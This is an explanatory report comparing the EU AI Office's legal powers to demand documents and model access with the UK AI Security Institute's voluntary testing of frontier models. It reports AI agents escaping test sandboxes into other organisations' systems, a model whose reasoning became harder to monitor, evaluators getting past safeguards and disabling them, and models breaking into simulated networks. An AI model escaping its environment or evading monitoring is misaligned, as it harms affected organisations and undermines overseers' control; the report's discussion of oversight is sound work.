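# How regulators learn about frontier AI models: legal powers to demand information compared with hands-on testing

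## Two ways a government can learn about an AI model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments want to know what these models can do and how well their developers control them, and they have two main ways to find out. The first is to legally require developers to hand over documents, report incidents and open their models to inspection. The European Union has had enforceable powers of this kind since 2 August 2026. The second is to test models that developers agree to give them access to, as public institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States do. It is an open question which approach gives a government better knowledge, and which gives it more influence when states discuss the risks of AI.

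Both ways are recent. Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments used to learn of a new model when the company announced it, or earlier if the company chose to tell them. Belfield adds that basing regulation on what a model can do would be more direct, but that people often discover this only after training, or even after release. Lawmakers therefore used the amount of computation in training as a proxy. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Someone still has to examine the models that such a threshold identifies as worth examining.

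### Why the developer knows more

Developers normally keep a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, on servers they control, along with the results of their own tests and logs of what the model did while staff and customers were using it. When the British government set up its testing institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), described "large insight gaps" between industry and everyone else. Most evaluations of the most advanced models took place inside the companies, and no outsider could verify the results.

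*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) finds that most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products. These sources rarely show the exact conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result. Some developers grant deeper access, usually under individual contracts whose terms are seldom public, but they keep considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

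What an outsider learns about a model can also go out of date. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. According to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, the version that a tester receives in the weeks before a release may differ too much from the version that the developer finally releases. A government's careful account may therefore describe a version that nobody uses.

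### Knowledge of the model, knowledge of the developer

A government can learn about an AI model and about its developer. Knowledge of the model covers what it can do and how easily someone can get around its safeguards, the refusals and filters that stop a released model from helping with dangerous requests. Knowledge of the developer covers what the company measured, what it decided based on those measurements, and what has gone wrong.

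The best way to find out whether a model can break into a company network unaided is to let it try. Evaluators build a mock network, give the model tools and a goal, run the attempt many times and count how often it succeeds. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this sort of work, and its results can already be compared over time. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from under 10% two years earlier. Those figures are old by now, but they came from AISI's own measurements. An official relying on a company document would get the answer second-hand, and would have to trust that the company's staff had tried hard enough to make the model succeed.

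Now suppose the official asks how often the model left its test environment last quarter. A test environment, or sandbox, is a closed-off computer system in which a developer runs a model so that its actions have no effect outside. The number of escapes depends on which tests the company ran, how well it built the sandbox and what its monitoring caught. No outside laboratory can reproduce that number, so if a count exists, it is in the developer's records. An evaluator could measure how readily the model tries to escape from a sandbox of the evaluator's own design, which would be useful but would be a different number.

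On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask how many times AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own by using software tools) had got out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and which of these incidents had occurred in Europe. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), in the Portuguese newspaper ECO, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, explained the request to journalists in Lisbon. She said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learnt of some cases from the press. She also said that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. If she is right, a demand for records can miss incidents, since a developer can hand over only what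 it noticed and wrote down.

The distinction does not match the two ways of learning exactly. A demand for documents also brings in some knowledge of the model, because a developer's files include its own test results, and the AI Act allows the Commission to order access to the model itself. Testers also learn a good deal about the companies they work with; the AI Security Institute describes "privileged access" to developers' approaches as one of its resources. Still, some things cannot be learned by testing a model. An evaluator may establish exactly how good a model is at hacking without learning whether its developer could stop a thief from copying the weights. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. They argue that risk arises from the way digital systems, computing hardware and a company's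 governance interact, and that a model can cause harm without ever going on sale.

### The three public bodies

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models. It has legal powers to request information, evaluate models, ask for corrective measures and apply sanctions, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that it had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. The Office can also get information from whistleblowers and from companies that build products on someone else's model, through secure channels described in the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

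AISI is a research organisation inside DSIT, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed it. It cannot compel anyone. DSIT said at the outset that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for decisions to release a model. No other British body fills that gap. Britain has no dedicated AI law, and in October 2026 ministers were only looking at how organisations might report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that such a duty might fall on the operators of essential services, who are the victims of these incidents, and not on the AI companies.

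The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 NIST (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The name changed again in autumn 2026. The centre's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists among its tasks making voluntary agreements with developers, running unclassified evaluations, and representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

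### What an evaluation is, and how deep the access goes

DSIT defines an evaluation as a thorough assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. These include how much it would help an attacker, what harm it might do to society, how well its safeguards hold, and whether it tends towards behaviour such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Alongside this definition, DSIT warned that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities and promised that the institute would never certify a system as "safe".

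The caution is justified because a model's success on a test is stronger evidence than its failure. Breaking into the mock network proves that a model can do it, but if a model fails, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it the wrong instructions, poor tools or too few attempts. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access makes evaluators more likely to miss a dangerous ability, an error called a false negative.

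At the shallowest level of access, an evaluator uses the public interface like any customer, and so can test the model only once it is on the market. When safeguards make the model refuse a request, the evaluator cannot see what it would otherwise have been able to do. Limits on the number of queries may also leave too few runs for sound statistics.

A developer can give evaluators deeper access by lending them a version of the model with the safeguards removed. It may supply a model that was never trained to refuse requests, and switch off the classifiers, which are separate filters that screen inputs and outputs. Some developers also let evaluators read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, which helps them tell whether the model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. Testing without safeguards makes sense because determined users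 do get past them. By December 2025, AISI had found a way around the safeguards in every system it tested. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers frequently provide the US centre with models that have had their safeguards removed.

Access to the weights allows deeper testing still. Evaluators can train the model further on data they choose, and can observe and alter its activations (the signals that pass through it as it computes). These methods can bring out abilities that questioning would never reveal. Such access also raises the risk that someone reconstructs or steals the model, but evaluators do not need their own copy. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and give evaluators the necessary controls through an interface, or have them work on its premises.

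Even complete access to a model's weights does not include the developer's internal records, which cover its test reports and transcripts, lists of incidents, logs of its agents' actions, and the papers behind its decisions. Developers may disclose very little from these records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, once received an assurance from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was better than no disclosure, but METR could not check it. The problem becomes acute after an incident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) classes the outside regulator as the typical investigator who can see only inputs, outputs and visible behaviour, and who needs the cooperation of whoever holds the model to learn more. A legal power to demand records is meant to make that cooperation compulsory.

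(The technical labels are treacherous. "Grey-box" access means a partial view of the model's internals in the paper by Charnock and colleagues, and logs without any view of the internals in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*.)

### Six yardsticks, and standing

Depth is the first thing to compare: how far a government gets beyond the public interface, into the model and into the company's files.

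Timing matters almost as much, because what regulators learn before a release can still change it. This is the main attraction of pre-deployment access, in which a developer lets outside testers use a model before the public can. But the access is often brief. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers, including AISI, had a week or less with Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

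Coverage means which developers and models a government can see. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, claimed in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. That access is broad, but it leaves out Chinese companies. A law applies to every developer that offers a model in the territory, including those that would never have volunteered access.

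Reliability is the chance that what a government learns is correct. Tests produce false negatives, and documents can be wrong or incomplete. The EU can fine a developer for incorrect or misleading answers, which discourages lying but does not uncover incidents the developer overlooked.

A government also needs to be free to publish what it has learnt or to act on it. An institute that wants access to a developer's next model has a reason to be tactful about the current one. A regulator that can impose sanctions depends less on the developer's goodwill.

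The last point of comparison is durability, meaning whether a government will still have access next year. In autumn 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers pending an American review. Narayan confirmed in October that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. But he conceded, in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Legislators can also weaken a statute, but they have to do it in public and it takes longer.

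All six concern what a government knows and what it can do with that knowledge, whereas standing is about how much weight other governments and developers give to what it says about AI risk, and whether they invite it to the talks. Good knowledge may well raise a government's standing. Britain has no major AI developer of its own, but Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in October 2026 that it was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines. One executive's compliment is weak evidence, and standing has other sources, such as a home-grown industry or a large market, which the EU has. Even so, AISI had already tested Anthropic's Mythos model by May 2026, while the Commission, whose enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, had held four or five meetings with the company about the model and could not say whether it would get access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate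 AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

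## The EU's powers to demand documents and to order access

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties it uses them to enforce. Since August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep documentation on it. Developers of models with systemic risk have also had to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This later deadline applies to few of today's frontier models because the field moves so fast.

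Under the AI Act, the Commission learns about a model in stages. The developer notifies the Commission that a large model is coming, then writes documents about it and assesses its risks. If the Commission still has questions, it can demand more documents and, eventually, access to the model.

### Notice before training

A developer must notify the European Commission when a model meets the threshold of 10^25 training operations. It must do so within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of knowing that it will, according to the official text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. Developers usually know early, because they reserve computing power long before training starts. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they should therefore estimate the total number of operations before the main training run begins.

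They can do this from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it actually reaches. Or they can work from the model's design. For a large dense language model, in which every parameter helps process every token (word fragment), the total number of operations is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (in effect, the weights) and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to run the token through the model and four to correct the parameters afterwards.

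The total includes the computation a developer uses to generate training data that it does not make public, even data it throws away. It excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger model that the developer then uses to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than one would expect from its total. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in the developer's estimate.

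The short notification gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer arrived at it. A developer may argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. It then has to supply evidence, and the Commission strongly advises it to include benchmark scores or forecasts, the number of parameters, the architecture and the training methods. The Commission therefore learns much more about a model when its developer contests its status than when the developer accepts it. The Commission will not exempt a model on the basis of safeguards the developer has added, and the developer's duties continue while the Commission decides.

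If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and fine the company. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This second power can apply to distilled models, but the Commission first has to find out about them without a notification from the developer.

### Documentation and Model Reports

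Article 53 requires developers to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The AI Office sees the technical documentation only if it asks for it. Developers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

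Article 55 sets out the safety duties, which are listed in an overview by the Arabic news site Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate those models and run adversarial tests, which are organised attempts to find a model's weaknesses and ways to misuse it. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from cyberattacks.

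These duties last for the model's whole life cycle. The Commission treats everything the developer does to the model, from the start of the main training run onwards, as part of that cycle. An update therefore does not create a new model, and the developer has to revise the existing documents. This partly answers the worry that knowledge of a model goes out of date within weeks, since the law makes the developer responsible for updating it, while outside testers have to repeat their work when the model changes.

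The Act states these duties in general terms, and the Code of Practice gives the details. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, and those that sign it give the AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks and safeguards. For most frontier models, this is the fullest account the Office receives without a formal request. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) also lists Amazon. Meta was the most prominent company that had not signed when Christoph wrote in May 2026.

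Meta has the same legal duties as signatories, but must show in some other way that it meets them. Christoph notes that the Commission has told companies outside the Code to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. Signing brings more trust, but no legal presumption that a company complies. In its guidelines, the Commission reserves that presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards, the official European technical standards meant to replace the Code eventually.

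### Requests, evaluations and fines

The Commission can demand the documents that developers have to keep, along with "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply. That wording, from the European Commission's *Article 91* page, is broad, but the Commission has to connect its question to a duty in the Act, so it cannot request information simply to find out where the technology is heading.

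The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 experts that advises the Commission, can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. Each request to a developer must state its legal basis and purpose, a deadline, and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

It is less clear whether a developer may decline a request. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office headed its first letters, in August 2026, "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies need not answer a simple request about AI systems, the finished products built on models, but risk a fine if they answer falsely. Article 91, which governs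 models, makes no exception for simple requests and states that the developer "shall supply the information requested". A developer that ignored even a simple request would take a considerable risk, though the powers are too new for the courts to have settled the point.

An evaluation goes further than a request for documents, because the Office examines the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its developer complies with the Act, if the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk at EU level, without first requesting documents. In both cases it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

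The Office may investigate systemic risk after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, but it could also act on an incident report, a newspaper story or its own suspicions. The Act mentions the alert only as a typical case ("in particular following a qualified alert"), though Christoph describes it as if it were a condition.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request mitigation measures, meaning changes that reduce a risk, only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. A developer's Model Report does not meet that condition, even if it is candid and alarming. The Commission can also request measures to bring a developer into compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation and the duty of foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. That clause omits Article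 55, which contains the safety duties.

With documents alone, the Commission can threaten a recall or a fine, but it cannot order a developer to make a model safer, which is a more modest step and often a more sensible one. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the Act does not require an evaluation first. It can also fine a developer for breaching Article 55. In what the Act calls a structured dialogue, a developer may offer to reduce a risk, and the Commission can then make the offer binding.

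Published accounts disagree about the fine for refusing to cooperate. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for developers that ignore an information request or deny access. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page contains no such lower tier. A developer faces the same maximum, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it:

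- breaks the rules for general-purpose models;
- fails to comply with an information request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- ignores a measure that the Commission has requested;
- fails to give access to a model for an evaluation.

A lower fine for withholding information would have given a company with something to hide a reason to stay silent. A 3% fine could cost Alphabet, Google's parent company, more than €9 billion, by Christoph's estimate.

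The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently. If the developer overlooked an incident because it barely monitored its agents, its incomplete answer might well be negligent, but if it monitored them carefully and still missed one, the Commission would have a weak case. Fines also take time, because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can later cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

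### What an access decision can demand

Article 92 covers access only briefly, listing technical interfaces, source code and "further appropriate technical means". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) provides the detail. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

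Under this regulation, an access decision can cover the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It can also cover the means to inspect and change the system's state while it is in use. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and may ask for more. The developer must remove technical restrictions that would seriously hamper the evaluation. The Commission can also set minimum speeds, so a company could not comply by offering a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

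The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If a developer can read the evaluators' questions, it can work out which risk worries them, and it could train the model to do well on those tests, which would then be useless for checking the next version.

On paper, this access is deeper than testers can count on under a voluntary agreement, where the developer decides what to offer. But the regulation deals with access to the model and the machines it runs on. The Commission would more naturally use Article 91 to get the developer's internal records, so it would probably need both powers to understand the model and the company.

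The Commission may appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can invite applications, draw on a standing list or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any ownership, staff or funding the expert shares with a developer, and any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. It must also check that the expert can keep the material secure, which is essential if the material includes a frontier model's weights. The developer may object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

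These rules protect the evaluation from the developer's influence, but they can also make qualified evaluators harder to find. Many of the people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do so while working for a developer, as employees or contractors, and Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as thin. The regulation requires the Commission to take such ties into account but does not make them an automatic bar, so the Commission has some room to put competence ahead of independence from developers.

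The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, such as when there is a risk of serious damage to health. The Commission can do this before it opens proceedings for a fine, and the measures can include keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. It does not need to have evaluated the model, so a worrying Model Report could be enough. A developer might challenge such an order in court, however, because Articles 91 to 93 and Article 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures.

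### An invented model from first estimate to evaluation

Suppose that on 1 September 2026 a company settles on a plan to train a dense language model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It estimates the computation with the formula above:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

The company's estimate of 1.2 × 10^25 floating-point operations is 20% above the threshold, so the company has until 15 September to notify the Commission. From the notification, the AI Office learns the company's name, the estimate and how it was calculated, but not what the model will be able to do, because the model does not exist yet. With an error of 30% either way, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25. If the company's honest estimate had been 0.95 × 10^25, it would not have had to notify, although the true figure could still have been above 1.2 × 10^25.

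The company releases the model on 1 March 2027. It has signed the Code's safety chapter, so the Office receives a Model Report. According to the report, the model completed 15 of 100 hacking tasks, and the company considers the risk acceptable. The Office now has a measure of the model's ability, a description of its safeguards and the company's reasons for releasing it. The report does not mention that the model refused to attempt 40 of the tasks, or that the company scored every refusal as a failure.

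On 5 April the Commission sends an information request for the transcripts and the scoring rules, and the company replies on 3 May. The Office finds the 40 refusals and recalculates. If it leaves them out, the model completed 15 of the 60 tasks it attempted, or 25%. If it assumes the model could have completed all 40 tasks it refused, the figure is 55%. The Office cannot tell from the transcripts which figure is closer to the truth, because they contain no attempt at those 40 tasks.

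The documents are therefore insufficient to judge whether the company evaluated its model properly, which gives the Office grounds for an evaluation. The Office consults the AI Board, and on 1 June the Commission adopts an access decision that requires the company to give access to the weights from 15 June, with logging switched off. The Commission's experts train the model to stop refusing and set it the 40 tasks again, of which it completes 30. Together with the original 15, this brings the share of tasks completed to 45%, three times the figure in the Model Report.

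The Office gets this result more than three months after the release and nine months after it first heard of the model. The Act sets only the two-week deadline for the notification, and the Commission could have set shorter deadlines for the other steps. If the Commission had suspected a systemic risk from the start, it could have gone straight to an evaluation without asking for the transcripts. It is less clear whether it could have ordered access in February, before the release.

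### Models that are not yet on the market

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also puts such work outside the Act's scope, as the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The legislators wanted to leave research alone, but recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024), preserves a company's duty to comply once it puts the model on the market.

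The Commission reads the Act as applying earlier in development than the exemption suggests. Under its guidelines, a model's life cycle begins with the main training run, and developers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. The notification duty would make little sense otherwise, since it can apply before training starts. The exemption and this reading are compatible if the company intends to sell the model, because it must then prepare during development for duties that the Commission will enforce after release.

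The EU's powers are poorly suited to models that a company never releases, or has not decided whether to release. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months, and the model can cause harm even if it has no customers. It is doubtful that the Commission could order access to such a model, because Article 92 applies to general-purpose models, and the definition may not cover an unreleased one.

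The dispute became practical in 2026, when agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal specialists consider the Act inapplicable to incidents in tests before a release. But according to the Euronews account that Hardwareluxx cites, a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. The Act gives the official's view some support, because the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. A model that has reached another company's servers is in the real world, although nobody planned the test that way. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

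The EU can learn that a model is coming before any outside tester could use it, but it may have no clear right to examine the model until it is on the market. An institute that relies on voluntary access never has a right to examine a model, but a developer can let it test an unreleased one without anyone having to ask how the law defines a model.

### Who decides what to measure

In the invented case, the result depended on how the company scored refusals. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, finds that OpenAI made the opposite choice in its published report on its GPT-6 Astra model. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the tasks it refused. This is the cautious choice, since it risks overstating a danger to avoid missing one. But Martino Lena objects that the report presents this choice about which error to prefer as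 a technical detail.

Her second example is the release of Astra. OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor and that monitoring it was less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on what it took to be the model's good behaviour, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. Better measurement of the model's reasoning would not settle how much oversight to give up. Someone has to decide that, and under the current rules it is the developer.

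Martino Lena argues that the Code leaves many such decisions to developers. It asks them to justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but gives them wide discretion over what counts as adequate justification. A company can then satisfy the Office while disclosing little, and two companies can report on the same risk in ways that nobody can compare. She proposes that the Office publish a list of the points in a model's life at which developers must make value judgements. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, but the Office would not prescribe their decisions.

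Her examples come from public documents, as she acknowledges, so OpenAI did not hide these decisions in the ordinary sense. The harder problem is that a reader has to know enough to recognise them. The Commission can ask about almost any decision under Article 91, but it first has to suspect that the decision was made. A public list would help, at least for the kinds of decision that someone had thought to include.

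She also doubts that more evaluators would help, because they would still work to the developers' standards. That is true of evaluators whom a developer hires, but under Article 92 the Commission's experts can choose their own tests and scoring, so they can correct a misleading figure, as in the invented case. They cannot decide what level of risk is acceptable. The Commission would need its own standard for that, and under the Code, developers are mostly asked to propose one.

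Complaints from companies that build products on a model offer one modest check that does not depend on the developer's account, because these companies see how the model behaves in practice. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets them complain about a suspected breach of Articles 53 to 55. They are unlikely to discover that a model could help to build a weapon, but they might well notice that its behaviour does not match its documentation.

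### Whether the Office can do the work

An evaluation like the one in the example requires people who can retrain a frontier model and design hacking tasks that its developer has not seen. The AI Office has had trouble finding them. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff but no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. Recent job advertisements offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading companies could earn seven figures. Candidates had to be EU citizens, and some took other jobs while waiting months for an answer.

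The Office compared poorly with Britain's AISI, which could pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two of the Office's staff had moved there that year. Transformer put the Office's budget at €46.5 million, compared with the £100 million AISI had started with. These figures are a year old, and the Office has grown since, but the difference in tasks matters as much as the difference in money. AISI's technical staff can spend their time on testing, while the Office has well over 100 responsibilities, by Transformer's count, and must also handle the copyright rules, the guidelines and its dealings with companies.

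The Office's workload has also increased, because it now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model and systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for the supervision of general-purpose models alone. The safety unit has just over 40 people as of 2026.

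The Office had attracted some well-regarded researchers by 2025, including one from AISI, and it can call on the Scientific Panel for expertise. But the panel's members cannot replace a permanent team that builds tests, maintains them and repeats them on every new model. The Office is also still working out how to evaluate models from inside a company. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, online in late November 2026, sought experts' advice on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders work within a developer for an extended period.

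Partly for these reasons, the Office prefers to talk first. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for cases where these are not enough. The Office has held such dialogues since 2025. In practice, the EU's way of learning about models is therefore closer to the British one than the statute suggests, because both depend on conversations in which companies choose how forthcoming to be. But a developer talking to the AI Office knows that the Office can turn to its formal powers if the answers are poor.

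No Article 92 evaluation was publicly known by the start of December 2026. One may still have taken place, because Article 92 does not require evaluations to be announced and the Commission has to protect confidential business information. But officials have publicly described only steps short of an evaluation. In November, Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the Office was still analysing the replies to its first information requests. According to ECO, she said that the first steps are always requests for information, though the Commission could also open investigations.

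## What the UK institute finds by testing models

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on developers' goodwill because it cannot compel them to give it access to their models. They think its access to unreleased models has been under threat. AISI's blog describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025, and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026 that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

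AISI is well funded for a body with no legal power to make developers give it access to their models. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for it in the 2026 Budget, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That is nearly twice its existing budget of £66 million a year. It pays less than the industry, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with bringing top technical people into government.

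### One test from access to publication

On 1 December 2026 AISI published its newest results, in which two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) calls such a network a cyber range, which lets a model attempt a whole attack without harming anyone. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

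In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a route for the attacker to find. Zero Energy had no planted route, so a model could succeed only by finding a weakness the builders had missed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

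AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It gave them the goal of gaining administrative control of the network's research section and left them to work out how. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

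Many real companies would be harder to break into than the simulated network. Nobody was watching it for intruders, and AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that worked badly with the simulation. The network was also small and ran entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services. A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login details. But AISI treats the results as a minimum because it expects that larger budgets or better tools could improve them.

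The prime minister saw the findings before the public did, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. AISI published them about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the released model had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI saw the report in advance or had any right to object to it. A right to delay or edit a report would matter a good deal to anyone relying on its findings.

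AISI cannot tell OpenAI what to do about the result, but other parts of the British state can act on it. In a companion post, Peter Haigh of the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. He also cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, as Help Net Security reports.

### From single skills to whole attacks

AISI needed a range as hard as Zero Energy because models had become too good at its easier tests. Its basic suite has 95 short cyber tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In a typical task, a capture-the-flag challenge, the model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of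 the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

Each of these tasks tests one skill, but a real attack takes dozens of steps. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

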